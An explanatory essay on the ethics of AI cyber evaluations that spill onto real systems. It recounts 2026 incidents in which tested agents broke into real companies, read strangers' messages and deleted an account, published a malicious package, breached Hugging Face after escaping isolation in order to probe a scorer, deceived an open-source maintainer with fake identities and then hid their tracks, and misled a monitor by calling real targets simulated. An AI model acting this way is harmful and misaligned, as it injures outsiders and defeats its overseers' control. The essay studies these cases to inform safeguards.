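# Research ethics for AI cyber evaluations that can reach real systems

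## What AI cyber evaluations are, and where the ethics of security research comes from

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI run these evaluations on their models before release. So do outside evaluators, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that builds test environments for developers. Most targets are imitations, but in 2026 several tests reached real computers and real people, as Anthropic described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI in its *Incident Report* (2026).

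An event of that kind, in which a model under test acts on a system or person outside the test, is a spill. The people and organisations affected are third parties, or outsiders, who neither run the evaluation nor agreed to take part in it. What evaluators owe them is a question of research ethics. Computer security researchers faced an earlier version of this question when they began to study live networks containing strangers' machines. A US working group answered it in Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues' *The Menlo Report* (2012), using principles borrowed largely from medicine.

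### How a cyber evaluation works

The evaluator first sets a task, commonly a capture-the-flag exercise, which human security experts also train on. Anthropic gives the model a fictional scenario and tells it that a piece of secret data (the flag) is on another machine on the network, but doesn't tell it how to get the data. The model works as an agent, running commands on its own computer, reading the output and deciding what to try next, over many steps and without human guidance. That computer is normally in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that keeps the agent away from the evaluator's other systems. The evaluator also sets the scope, meaning the targets, actions and networks that the evaluation permits.

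Capturing one flag tests one skill. To test a whole attack, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network that serves as the target. AISI's experts arrange the network's hosts, services and vulnerabilities in a chain, so that each break-in makes the next one possible. A run is one attempt by one model or one team of agents. Evaluators repeat runs because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. They also limit each run to a set number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The score is the share of runs that reached the flag, or the average number of steps completed.

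*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports AISI's April 2026 tests of an Anthropic model. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI then gave it ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over and that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The model took over the whole network three times and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. Performance was still improving when attempts reached their limit of 100 million tokens, so the 22-step average probably understates what the model could do with a larger budget. The model failed on a second simulated network, built around the technology that runs industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI learned little about how it would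 perform against industrial systems.

Neither range had active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and promised harder targets. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models had compromised one such target, Zero Energy, a hardened simulated company network in which AISI had planted no attack path. Once strong models all beat an easy simulation, evaluators can no longer use it to tell them apart and need something closer to a real system. This drift towards realism matters for the ethics. AISI had already said in April that it would also track how AI-driven hunts for vulnerabilities perform on real-world systems.

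Some evaluations can affect outsiders even when they involve no network to attack. In the benchmark ExploitBench, a model writes working attacks on known software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI worried that the model may have seen the answers in training, so it assembled 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI had to start disclosing to V8's maintainers.

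### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

Developers usually release frontier models with classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous behaviour. Evaluators often switch the cyber classifiers off, and Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack the model's safety training as well. Evaluators remove these protections because a low score with the filters on could mean either a weak model or a good filter, and a developer deciding how strong the filters must be needs to know which. Anthropic says that testing models in this state is safe only with proper containment, meaning the technical and organisational measures that keep a test's effects inside its scope.

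Internet access has a different rationale. It let the agents in AISI's tests find their own tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's, as OpenAI (2026) explained after two external evaluations of its models had gone out of bounds. AISI described both removing filters and allowing internet access as common practice in the field, but they do not look equally necessary. Testing what the underlying model can do requires removing the filters, whereas an internet connection adds realism, and Anthropic means most of its evaluations to run without one. AISI has since changed its default, so that its staff must justify internet access instead of assuming it. By October 2026 it had tightened its network controls, added live monitoring and resumed most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

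The best argument for running such tests is that their results affect how models are developed and released. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. After Astra reached this threshold in evaluations, OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release, and planned to give a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber abilities first. When OpenAI released the model in September, it isolated it more strictly inside the company and monitored all its tool use outside the company, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

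Anthropic split a single model into two products for similar reasons. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has filters on high-risk work such as cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those filters and goes to a small number of trusted partners. For Claude Sonnet 5, which is much weaker at cyber tasks, Anthropic used safeguards like those of its earlier Opus models.

Governments also use the results. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, such figures inform government planning and, through the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advice to businesses. In the United States, the White House has settled on a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities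 of advanced models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Giving up the tests would therefore also do harm, including to the outsiders whom a spill can hurt, since they too are safer when developers know what they are releasing.

### From Belmont to Menlo

The principles come from medicine, where they were a response to scandals. Nazi doctors had experimented on prisoners in concentration camps. In the United States, researchers in the Tuskegee study withheld effective treatment from poor Black men to follow the course of untreated syphilis. In 1974, a US law created a national commission to identify ethical principles for research on people. The commission's *Belmont Report* (1979) set out three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The commission preferred broad principles to a code of rules because rules often conflict and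 fit complicated cases badly.

Federal departments later wrote these standards into a regulation, the Common Rule. It requires a committee, called an institutional review board (IRB), to approve and monitor research on human subjects. An IRB can waive consent when the risk is minimal, and it can stop a study.

The Menlo working group took over Belmont's three principles, reworked them for research on information and communication technology, and added a fourth.

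Respect for persons means that people decide for themselves whether to take part in research, and that those less able to decide are protected. Researchers should obtain informed consent or ask a review board to waive it. The Menlo Report extends this principle to people who are not the targets of the research but are affected by it.

Beneficence is the duty to avoid harm, reduce probable harms and increase probable benefits. The working group wanted researchers to systematically assess the harms and benefits for everyone with a stake in the research, and to plan in advance how to limit any damage, including a list of whom to contact.

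Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. Researchers should choose subjects for reasons related to the research question, and should not single out a group because it is convenient.

The added principle, respect for law and public interest, requires researchers to find out which laws and contracts apply to their work, to be open about their methods and results, and to be accountable for what they do.

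### Why security research needed its own statement

Security researchers mostly act on machines. They record network traffic, run malicious software or probe programs for flaws, and the people this may hurt are far away, numerous and usually nameless. The Common Rule fits such work poorly. It defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. Someone who crashes a stranger's server in an experiment may do neither, yet still cut thousands of people off from a service they depend on. Many computing researchers concluded that they had no human subjects and never sought IRB review. One participant in the Menlo meetings recalled colleagues who insisted that they worked only with bytes. He thought a medical researcher could just as well claim to work only with blood samples.

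Consent is hard to get for the same reason. The Menlo working group gave the example of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled by a criminal. A researcher studying one may be dealing with hundreds of thousands of home computers and cannot realistically contact all their owners.

The group proposed that researchers and boards judge ethical concern by whether work could harm people, rather than by whether it involves "human subjects". Its examples of technology that could cause harm include medical devices inside the body and the controllers of critical infrastructure. This test seems the most useful part of Menlo for cyber evaluations, which may harm outsiders whom nobody is studying.

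### How the Menlo Report came about

The Menlo Report's principles have less official standing than their basis in the Belmont Report might suggest. *Ethics governance development* (Finn and Shilton, 2023) reconstructs their history from documents and interviews with eleven of the fifteen people named in the Menlo Report. The work began in a US Department of Homeland Security data-sharing programme that gave researchers access to records of real network traffic. From 2009, the organisers held ethics workshops alongside the programme's regular meetings.

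They had cases from the field to draw on. In 2007 one team had shown how to identify the sources in a supposedly anonymous dataset that colleagues had shared. Other researchers had taken over botnets that sent spam, or recorded traffic on Tor, a network that people rely on for anonymity. Legal scholars were warning that some network measurement might break wiretapping law. Conference review committees kept receiving work that was technically good but ethically dubious, and they had no agreed grounds for rejecting it.

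Who took part depended largely on convenience. One participant remembered about 50 people at the early workshops, 40 of them computer scientists; most of the rest were lawyers or members of IRBs. Finn and Shilton found that ethicists were largely absent, and that there were no social scientists or representatives of the public. The researchers behind the controversial studies were missing too. So nobody at the workshops represented the distant strangers whom the principles were supposed to protect. The same could happen when AI companies and evaluators write standards for their own tests among themselves.

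The fourth principle, which combines respect for law with public interest, was a compromise. Some members thought existing law gave enough protection and feared that Belmont's framework would bring in burdensome regulation. Others wanted to treat network data as data about people. Both sides could accept the combined principle, but it left researchers largely to their own judgement when law and public interest conflict.

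Homeland Security published the Menlo Report for comment in December 2011, received sixteen responses, and never completed the process that could have made it a binding rule. Its limited influence came through conferences. In 2013 USENIX Security, one of the leading venues, began requiring authors to disclose whether their work on human subjects had gone through ethics review, and other major conferences followed. Finn and Shilton are cautious about crediting the report for this change, because one conference had already adopted an ethics requirement in 2009, with two future Menlo authors on its committee. Conference requirements have little force over AI cyber evaluations, because developers report these mainly in blog posts and in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release, which conference committees cannot reject.

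### An instrument that chooses its own actions

The Menlo working group considered research tools that escape the researcher's control. In its example, a researcher runs live malicious software to watch the criminals who control it, and the software infects other people's computers despite several layers of protection. The group wanted review boards to weigh that risk against the value of understanding the software. Earlier, in the 1980s, a US graduate student built a virus to expose weaknesses in computer networks, and the profession argued over whether such experiments were acceptable.

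A virus, however, runs code that somebody wrote, and an investigator can study that code to work out, at least roughly, what it will do to a machine it reaches. An agent in a cyber evaluation receives a goal and chooses its own steps, which are not always the ones its evaluators had in mind. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating on cyber tasks with clear rules and a defined path to the solution. All five took shortcuts or prohibited actions in some runs, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Those runs took place in simulated environments, so the figures measure rule-breaking and are of little use for estimating how often a spill would occur.

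The tendency also varies between models. OpenAI planted tempting targets in a simulated test and found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, pursued them in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it cannot show how the model would behave in situations its makers did not think to test.

Under the Menlo Report, researchers identify everyone who has a stake in the work before it begins, then apply the four principles to those people. An evaluator can still list the owners of the systems in scope, but who else has a stake depends on choices the agent has not yet made. In July 2026, for example, an agent in AISI's test picked out the maintainer of an open-source project, researched them and tried to deceive them.

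## How tests have reached outsiders' systems

AISI's agent could reach that maintainer because AISI had given it internet access, whereas other evaluators believed their agents had none. In 2026, cyber evaluations reached outsiders in three ways: evaluators left internet access open by mistake, evaluators granted it on purpose, or models broke through the isolation meant to keep them offline. Robinson (2026), the founder of a publication on cybersecurity and legal technology, warned against treating that summer's disclosures as repeats of a single escape, because the controls had failed in different ways. The cases also differ in who was harmed and who noticed.

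### Internet access left open by mistake

In late July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cyber evaluations for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe, according to a later Anthropic assessment.

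All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude could get online, and neither company knew it. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two. The prompts also told the models to attack without listing permitted targets or limiting where they could look for the flag. Seven runs reached outsiders' systems, and each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

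In the case that Anthropic first judged the most serious, Irregular tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into the company's production database, the live database that a business runs on. Irregular invented a company for the test. It normally checks that such companies' names don't belong to anyone, but this time it overlooked a little-known website with a matching domain, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

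In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from the simulated target, looked for anything else that might belong to the company, and found the real company's systems. Irregular says the instructions had included the target's addresses inside the simulated network, but listing those addresses didn't tell the model to stay within them.

Across the four runs, Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In the most aggressive run, which Anthropic examined most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it turned to the real site. It downloaded the email addresses of all the site's users, read their chat histories and deleted an account. In its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, it counted 433 users and described them as real. It stopped only when the site's server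 no longer responded.

Opus 4.7 also found signs that others had been there earlier, such as a user registered as "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects that other AI agents left them. This is plausible because Irregular ran the same scenario for several customers, and models from more than one of them attacked the site. Robinson identifies Meta and OpenAI as the other affected customers. Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a weakness at a company it did not name, after a mistake by Meta's evaluator gave the model internet access. Meta has not confirmed a press report that the model also changed the company's internal systems.

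Irregular says that everything its customers disclosed after 30 July concerns the same underlying issue, so anyone counting test-environment failures should count that issue once. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) instead presented the disclosures of 4 August, the day OpenAI reported its case, as part of a growing string of incidents. The company that owned the site might reasonably count each model that broke in as a separate intrusion. Irregular says only that models targeted the domain "a limited number of times".

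Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario. That fits the shared name, but Anthropic's other three incidents happened in other scenarios.

In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 harmed a company it had no information about. The model found instructions in its fictional network that told new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. It planned to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, and wait for the fictional company to install it. Registering on PyPI took most of the session. At one point the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account.

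The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sealed environments to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that vendor's live database. It was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out. The damage stayed small partly because of who happened to install the package, which neither the model nor its evaluators controlled.

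The remaining two incidents started when the exercise itself broke down. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model searched for it online, scanning roughly 9,000 potential targets. It assumed neighbouring machines were targets set up for other contestants, and it broke into one company's system, where it downloaded files and planted a script for controlling the machine remotely. It stopped after recognising a real company's name.

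An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It identified the task as impossible and tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it got into an outsider's machine, gained administrator rights, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. The session ended when the model ran out of tokens.

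A working way to end the task early would probably have prevented this last intrusion. When Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that let it end a broken task without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of losing its target.

### Anthropic's two explanations

In July, Anthropic judged that the three incidents it then knew of were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. The harness is the software that runs the test, and alignment is the match between a model's behaviour and what its developer intends. The evaluator had told the models that they had no internet access, so they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic called this arguably reasonable, but conceded that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

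Anthropic has since revised that explanation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It still identifies the open connection as the trigger, but adds two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

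The evidence is most worrying for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each output that the model had received during the run, on its own, to a fresh instance of the same model. The fresh instances judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled its evidence as real at only 1% of its steps.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the model in the run had been told in its prompt that there was no internet, and the fresh instances had not. Even an unbiased reader would have needed more convincing after being told that. Some of the gap may therefore come from the evaluator's false statement rather than from bias in the model.

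Anthropic interrupted the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. That figure had fallen close to zero by the time it published the package, even though the model had seen far more of the real internet.

Anthropic also replayed the run from chosen points, editing what the model had just seen and letting it continue. When signs of a real network were added just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the model said that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. The share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%, which suggests that a mistaken belief about the target was not the whole problem.

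A blunt enough correction did change Mythos 5's behavior. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the machine was a live host on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the upload by its original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and found hints of doubts that Mythos 5 didn't write down. The company treats this evidence as weak because the tools' descriptions can be wrong.

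Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real but acted as though it had permission. In unedited replays, it acted against the real site about 69% of the time, and adding a record showing that the business was several years old made almost no difference. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was read-only. A firm note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

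Without prompting, the model's reasoning mentioned who owned the site or who had authorised the attack in only 1.5% of replays. But when Anthropic asked it who exactly had granted permission, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted.

In July, Anthropic noted that the research model, its newest, was the one that had stopped by itself. It said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, though it wanted more tests. Anthropic then replayed the run from the moment the model recognised that the company was real. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so on most other tries the company would have faced a longer attack.

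Some better evidence of improvement comes from a simulated exercise that Anthropic built, whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. However, the newer models did harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. It is less clear how they would act if they wrongly concluded the same about the real internet.

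Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its training, but it now regards one decision as a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that included impossible tasks and rewarded the model for accepting failure. It chose the version without these exercises, partly because employees found that version much more usable. When it later trained another copy of the model on a broader set of such exercises, biased reasoning declined.

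The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and the open connection explains why the models could reach outsiders' systems. The models' faults help explain why the intrusions went on for so long after the warning signs appeared.

The revised account also weakens Anthropic's July suggestion that a prompt clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so most of it took place long after the opening prompt. But the replays tested reminders given to a model that was already heading out of scope, and a limit stated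 at the start might work better.

Both explanations come from the developer of the models. Anthropic has also engaged METR to investigate the four incidents independently.

### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI's incident occurred while it was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, for 122 runs in total, with the developers' classifiers turned off and internet access knowingly left on.

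Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of those runs took 19 actions outside the permitted scope, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent came to think that the way to solve the range was through a public open-source project. It proposed a malicious change to the project's code, which needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. After someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under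 a new name. A human maintainer refused the change, so the code never entered the project.

The agent also sent other people messages and files meant to get them, or the AI coding tools they used, to run malicious code. One member of the public suspected this and opened the code in a sealed environment. Another agent left public notes on GitHub, which hosts the project, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and material left behind this way, so one run was now affecting the next through an outsider's website.

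AISI found no real-world harm, though it says a few actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. It seems to mean harm such as infected software. A person still spent time dealing with fictitious colleagues, and GitHub, whose terms of service the agents had broken, had to help clean up what they left behind. AISI also says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

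In its technical report, AISI described the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted. The wording is careful because AISI has not determined when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Its early analysis gave mixed results.

AISI gives several reasons for what happened. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the range without leaving the intended scope. This can't be the full explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and says it had not been clear that models trained for alignment needed such an instruction. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and did not revisit that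 decision quickly enough as they improved.

The last reason seems the most important. Anthropic and Irregular were wrong about whether the test had internet access, which somebody could have checked by trying to load a web page from inside it. AISI knew its set-up well but misjudged what the agents would do with it.

### A breach of isolation

OpenAI had taken more precautions than either. Its evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to exploit software flaws and retrieve a flag. The agents ran with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI (2026) called a highly isolated environment. They had no direct internet access and could reach the network only to install software packages through an internal service. The agents got past these restrictions, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. The attack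 lasted from 9 to 13 July.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They found that about 700 agents had joined it, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can now use, also took part.

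OpenAI first said that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already had a way of producing a flag for any task, and had attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in case it rejected flags obtained by cheating. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its flag, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

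The agents had reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials that its services use. The company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts, and it verified that its published software was clean, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for suspicious activity. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data, and that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had copied some of that data into a public dataset.

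To find out what had happened, Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged actions. It tried using commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were among the models that blocked the requests. The evaluator had relaxed the safeguards on its own models for the test, but the company they attacked faced the full safeguards when it tried to investigate. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

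Most of the agents' actions failed, and the agents also showed some restraint. A Hugging Face employee who helped write up the attack noticed that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Hugging Face could not have known during the attack that the agents would keep using it.

OpenAI also found that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The models only read information in two of the accounts and used the other two in their operations. OpenAI found a few more accounts that models had entered during other evaluations. Hugging Face clarified that the agents had come in through an unsecured service run by a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and that Modal's own infrastructure was intact, after early reports said that the agents had got into Modal's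 systems. The outsider in that case was the customer, and an evaluator that listed only the large platforms its agents might touch would have missed it.

### Cause, harm and detection compared

Anthropic and Irregular both believed a barrier was in place, but there was none. AISI knowingly left internet access open, and OpenAI built a barrier that its models got through. A stricter prompt or a check of the connection might have protected the owner of the shared name, but neither would have done much to protect Hugging Face.

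Many of the agents were stuck, a cause common to all three routes. The research model had lost its target, the early Opus 4.6 had broken its target, and some of AISI's agents had a faulty prompt. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Evaluators can foresee this hazard because they can usually find out before a test whether a task has a solution. But some of AISI's runs showed that using only solvable tasks would not remove the danger.

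A stuck agent doesn't always harm outsiders. Frontier Security, a US testing company, evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in an environment that blocked most of the web but left GitHub reachable. The model downloaded the benchmark's public files and read the answers, Robinson reports. This spoiled the test, but the model didn't break into anyone's system. OpenAI's agents and Kimi both looked outside the test for a way to pass it, and the effects on outsiders differed largely because of what each could reach and do there.

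The attack on Hugging Face was by far the largest, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. But a larger attack doesn't necessarily do more harm to individuals. In the published accounts, the clearest harm to ordinary users came from Opus 4.7, a weaker model working without other agents, which read strangers' chats and deleted an account. Irregular says that the site lacked several common security practices and that most frontier models could easily have exploited it. Hugging Face, by contrast, had its own security team, which caught the agents. The outsiders who are easiest to harm by accident are probably also the least able to notice it.

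Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. On 19 July, an alert inside OpenAI led to an investigation, and on 20 July the company connected the activity to its own test. Its first public statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert, but Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by then.

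OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, during training, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, agents caused an outage in an internal service, which the security team repaired. The leaders handling the outage didn't know the full significance of what the first team had seen, and cyber evaluations resumed. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

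AISI did better. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor, and it had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the activity had started three days earlier, and general security monitoring caught it, rather than a system built to watch the evaluation.

Nobody noticed the Claude incidents while they were happening. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic got in touch with had not detected anything, and Anthropic found the January intrusion only in August. Anthropic began looking because of a public disclosure by OpenAI, and its first search missed a case. The number of known incidents is therefore best treated as a minimum.

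Incidents are hard to detect partly because a cyber evaluation consists of attacks, so ordinary alarms go off all the time. According to Irregular, the incidents were also rare and usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of turns. A model's description of its actions can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, built on a Claude model, over the transcript in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that everything around it was simulated. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and kept only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

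## Duties to people outside the test

Neither evaluators nor outsiders can count on noticing when a test reaches outside systems, so evaluators have to meet most of their duties to outsiders before a run starts. Under the Menlo Report's principle of beneficence, researchers list everyone the work could affect and the harms each could suffer, estimate and reduce those harms, and then ask whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. People disagree mostly about the last step, because the outsiders never agreed to any risk, but the earlier steps settle more than one might expect.

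### Outsiders and what they stand to lose

Suppose that an evaluator repeats AISI's test of July 2026, with open internet access. Outsiders have a stake in the test even though the evaluator owns the simulated network under attack. An agent that wants to run its code on a target may deliver it through software that the target installs, which affects the software's maintainers and everyone else who installs it. The agent needs accounts to publish code, so the test also affects code hosts, package registries and email providers. An agent searching for a fictional company may find a real one instead, which gives that company and its customers a stake too.

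*The Menlo Report* also covers those customers, as people whom research can harm indirectly, through the owner of the computer. It counts malicious actors among the stakeholders too, because criminals read security research. In a cyber evaluation, criminals could also exploit what an agent leaves behind, such as the accounts and instructions that AISI's agents left in public and later agents picked up. AISI also found that an agent had tried to plant instructions where it expected other people's AI systems to read and execute them, so the people outside the test could include anyone who uses an AI coding tool.

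| Outsider | Harm if the attack works | Harm even if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer of an open-source project | Malicious code goes out under the project's name | Hours lost to checking code and answering invented people |
| People who install the project's software | Infected machines, stolen credentials | Slower updates while maintainers investigate |
| Code host or package registry | Its service spreads malware | Staff time for removing accounts and warning users |
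| Small firm with weak security | Stolen or deleted data, downtime | Overloaded servers, the cost of an investigation |
| That firm's customers | Strangers read their messages | Worry, if the firm has to warn them |
| Users of AI coding tools | The tool runs an attacker's instructions | Time spent checking what the tool did |

Deception can harm people outside a test even when there is no attack. In 2021 OHRP, the US office that oversees the protection of people in research, held a workshop on research risks to third parties. One speaker described a professor of organisational behaviour who wanted to see how restaurant managers would respond to a complaint. He wrote to 200 top restaurants in one city, falsely claiming that a diner had got severe food poisoning. According to OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), the false complaint could have put restaurant workers' jobs at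 risk.

Deception also harms people other than those deceived. A maintainer who has dealt with several fictitious colleagues has good reason to distrust the next newcomer, who may be an honest volunteer. A search for infected computers would not reveal this loss of trust, and it is hard to measure. Speakers at the OHRP workshop admitted that they could not measure public trust well either, though several thought it was a main reason for protecting outsiders.

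### Estimating and reducing the harm

In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), SACHRP, a committee that advises the US government on human research, proposed describing risks to outsiders by their probability, magnitude, foreseeability and causal proximity (how directly the harm follows from the research). The committee had medical and social studies in mind, but an evaluator can consider all four.

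Probability is the hardest to estimate. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in about one run in five, while the other six models together did so in one run of 79. A risk estimate based on those six models would have been far too low for Mythos 5, and evaluators usually want to test a model because it is new. It therefore seems safer to plan around magnitude, the worst that an agent could do with the access it has. The Menlo working group likewise wanted researchers to prepare for harms that are unlikely but severe.

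An unlikely harm can still be foreseeable, and SACHRP pointed out that a harm nobody could have predicted may turn out to be common. AISI knew that internet access carried a risk because it had weighed that risk for earlier models. Since the disclosures of summer 2026, no evaluator can plausibly call a spill of this kind unforeseeable.

Evaluators can hardly claim that harm is not a direct result of the test just because the agent chose its own actions. At the OHRP workshop, Seema Shah, a professor of medical ethics, raised the related legal idea of an intervening cause, which is someone who acts between the first person and the injury. The participants also discussed volunteers whom researchers have infected on purpose and who use their right to leave a study while still contagious. Holly Fernandez Lynch, another professor of medical ethics, held that researchers must anticipate and plan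 for this. If researchers have to plan for an adult volunteer's free choices, evaluators have at least as much reason to plan for the actions of an agent whose goal they set and whose filters they removed.

The Menlo working group wanted review boards to compare research risks with those people face in ordinary computer use, where programs crash and malicious software spreads anyway. By that standard, one more malicious code proposal adds little to the risk a maintainer already faces. Shah gave this view some support, since people have often learned to protect themselves against common risks but cannot do so against unusual ones. However, criminals largely determine how dangerous the internet is, so this standard would allow cyber evaluators to do more harm as criminals do more. AISI's case was also unusual, because its staff had never before seen an agent use social engineering, the manipulation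 of people to get past security, against real targets.

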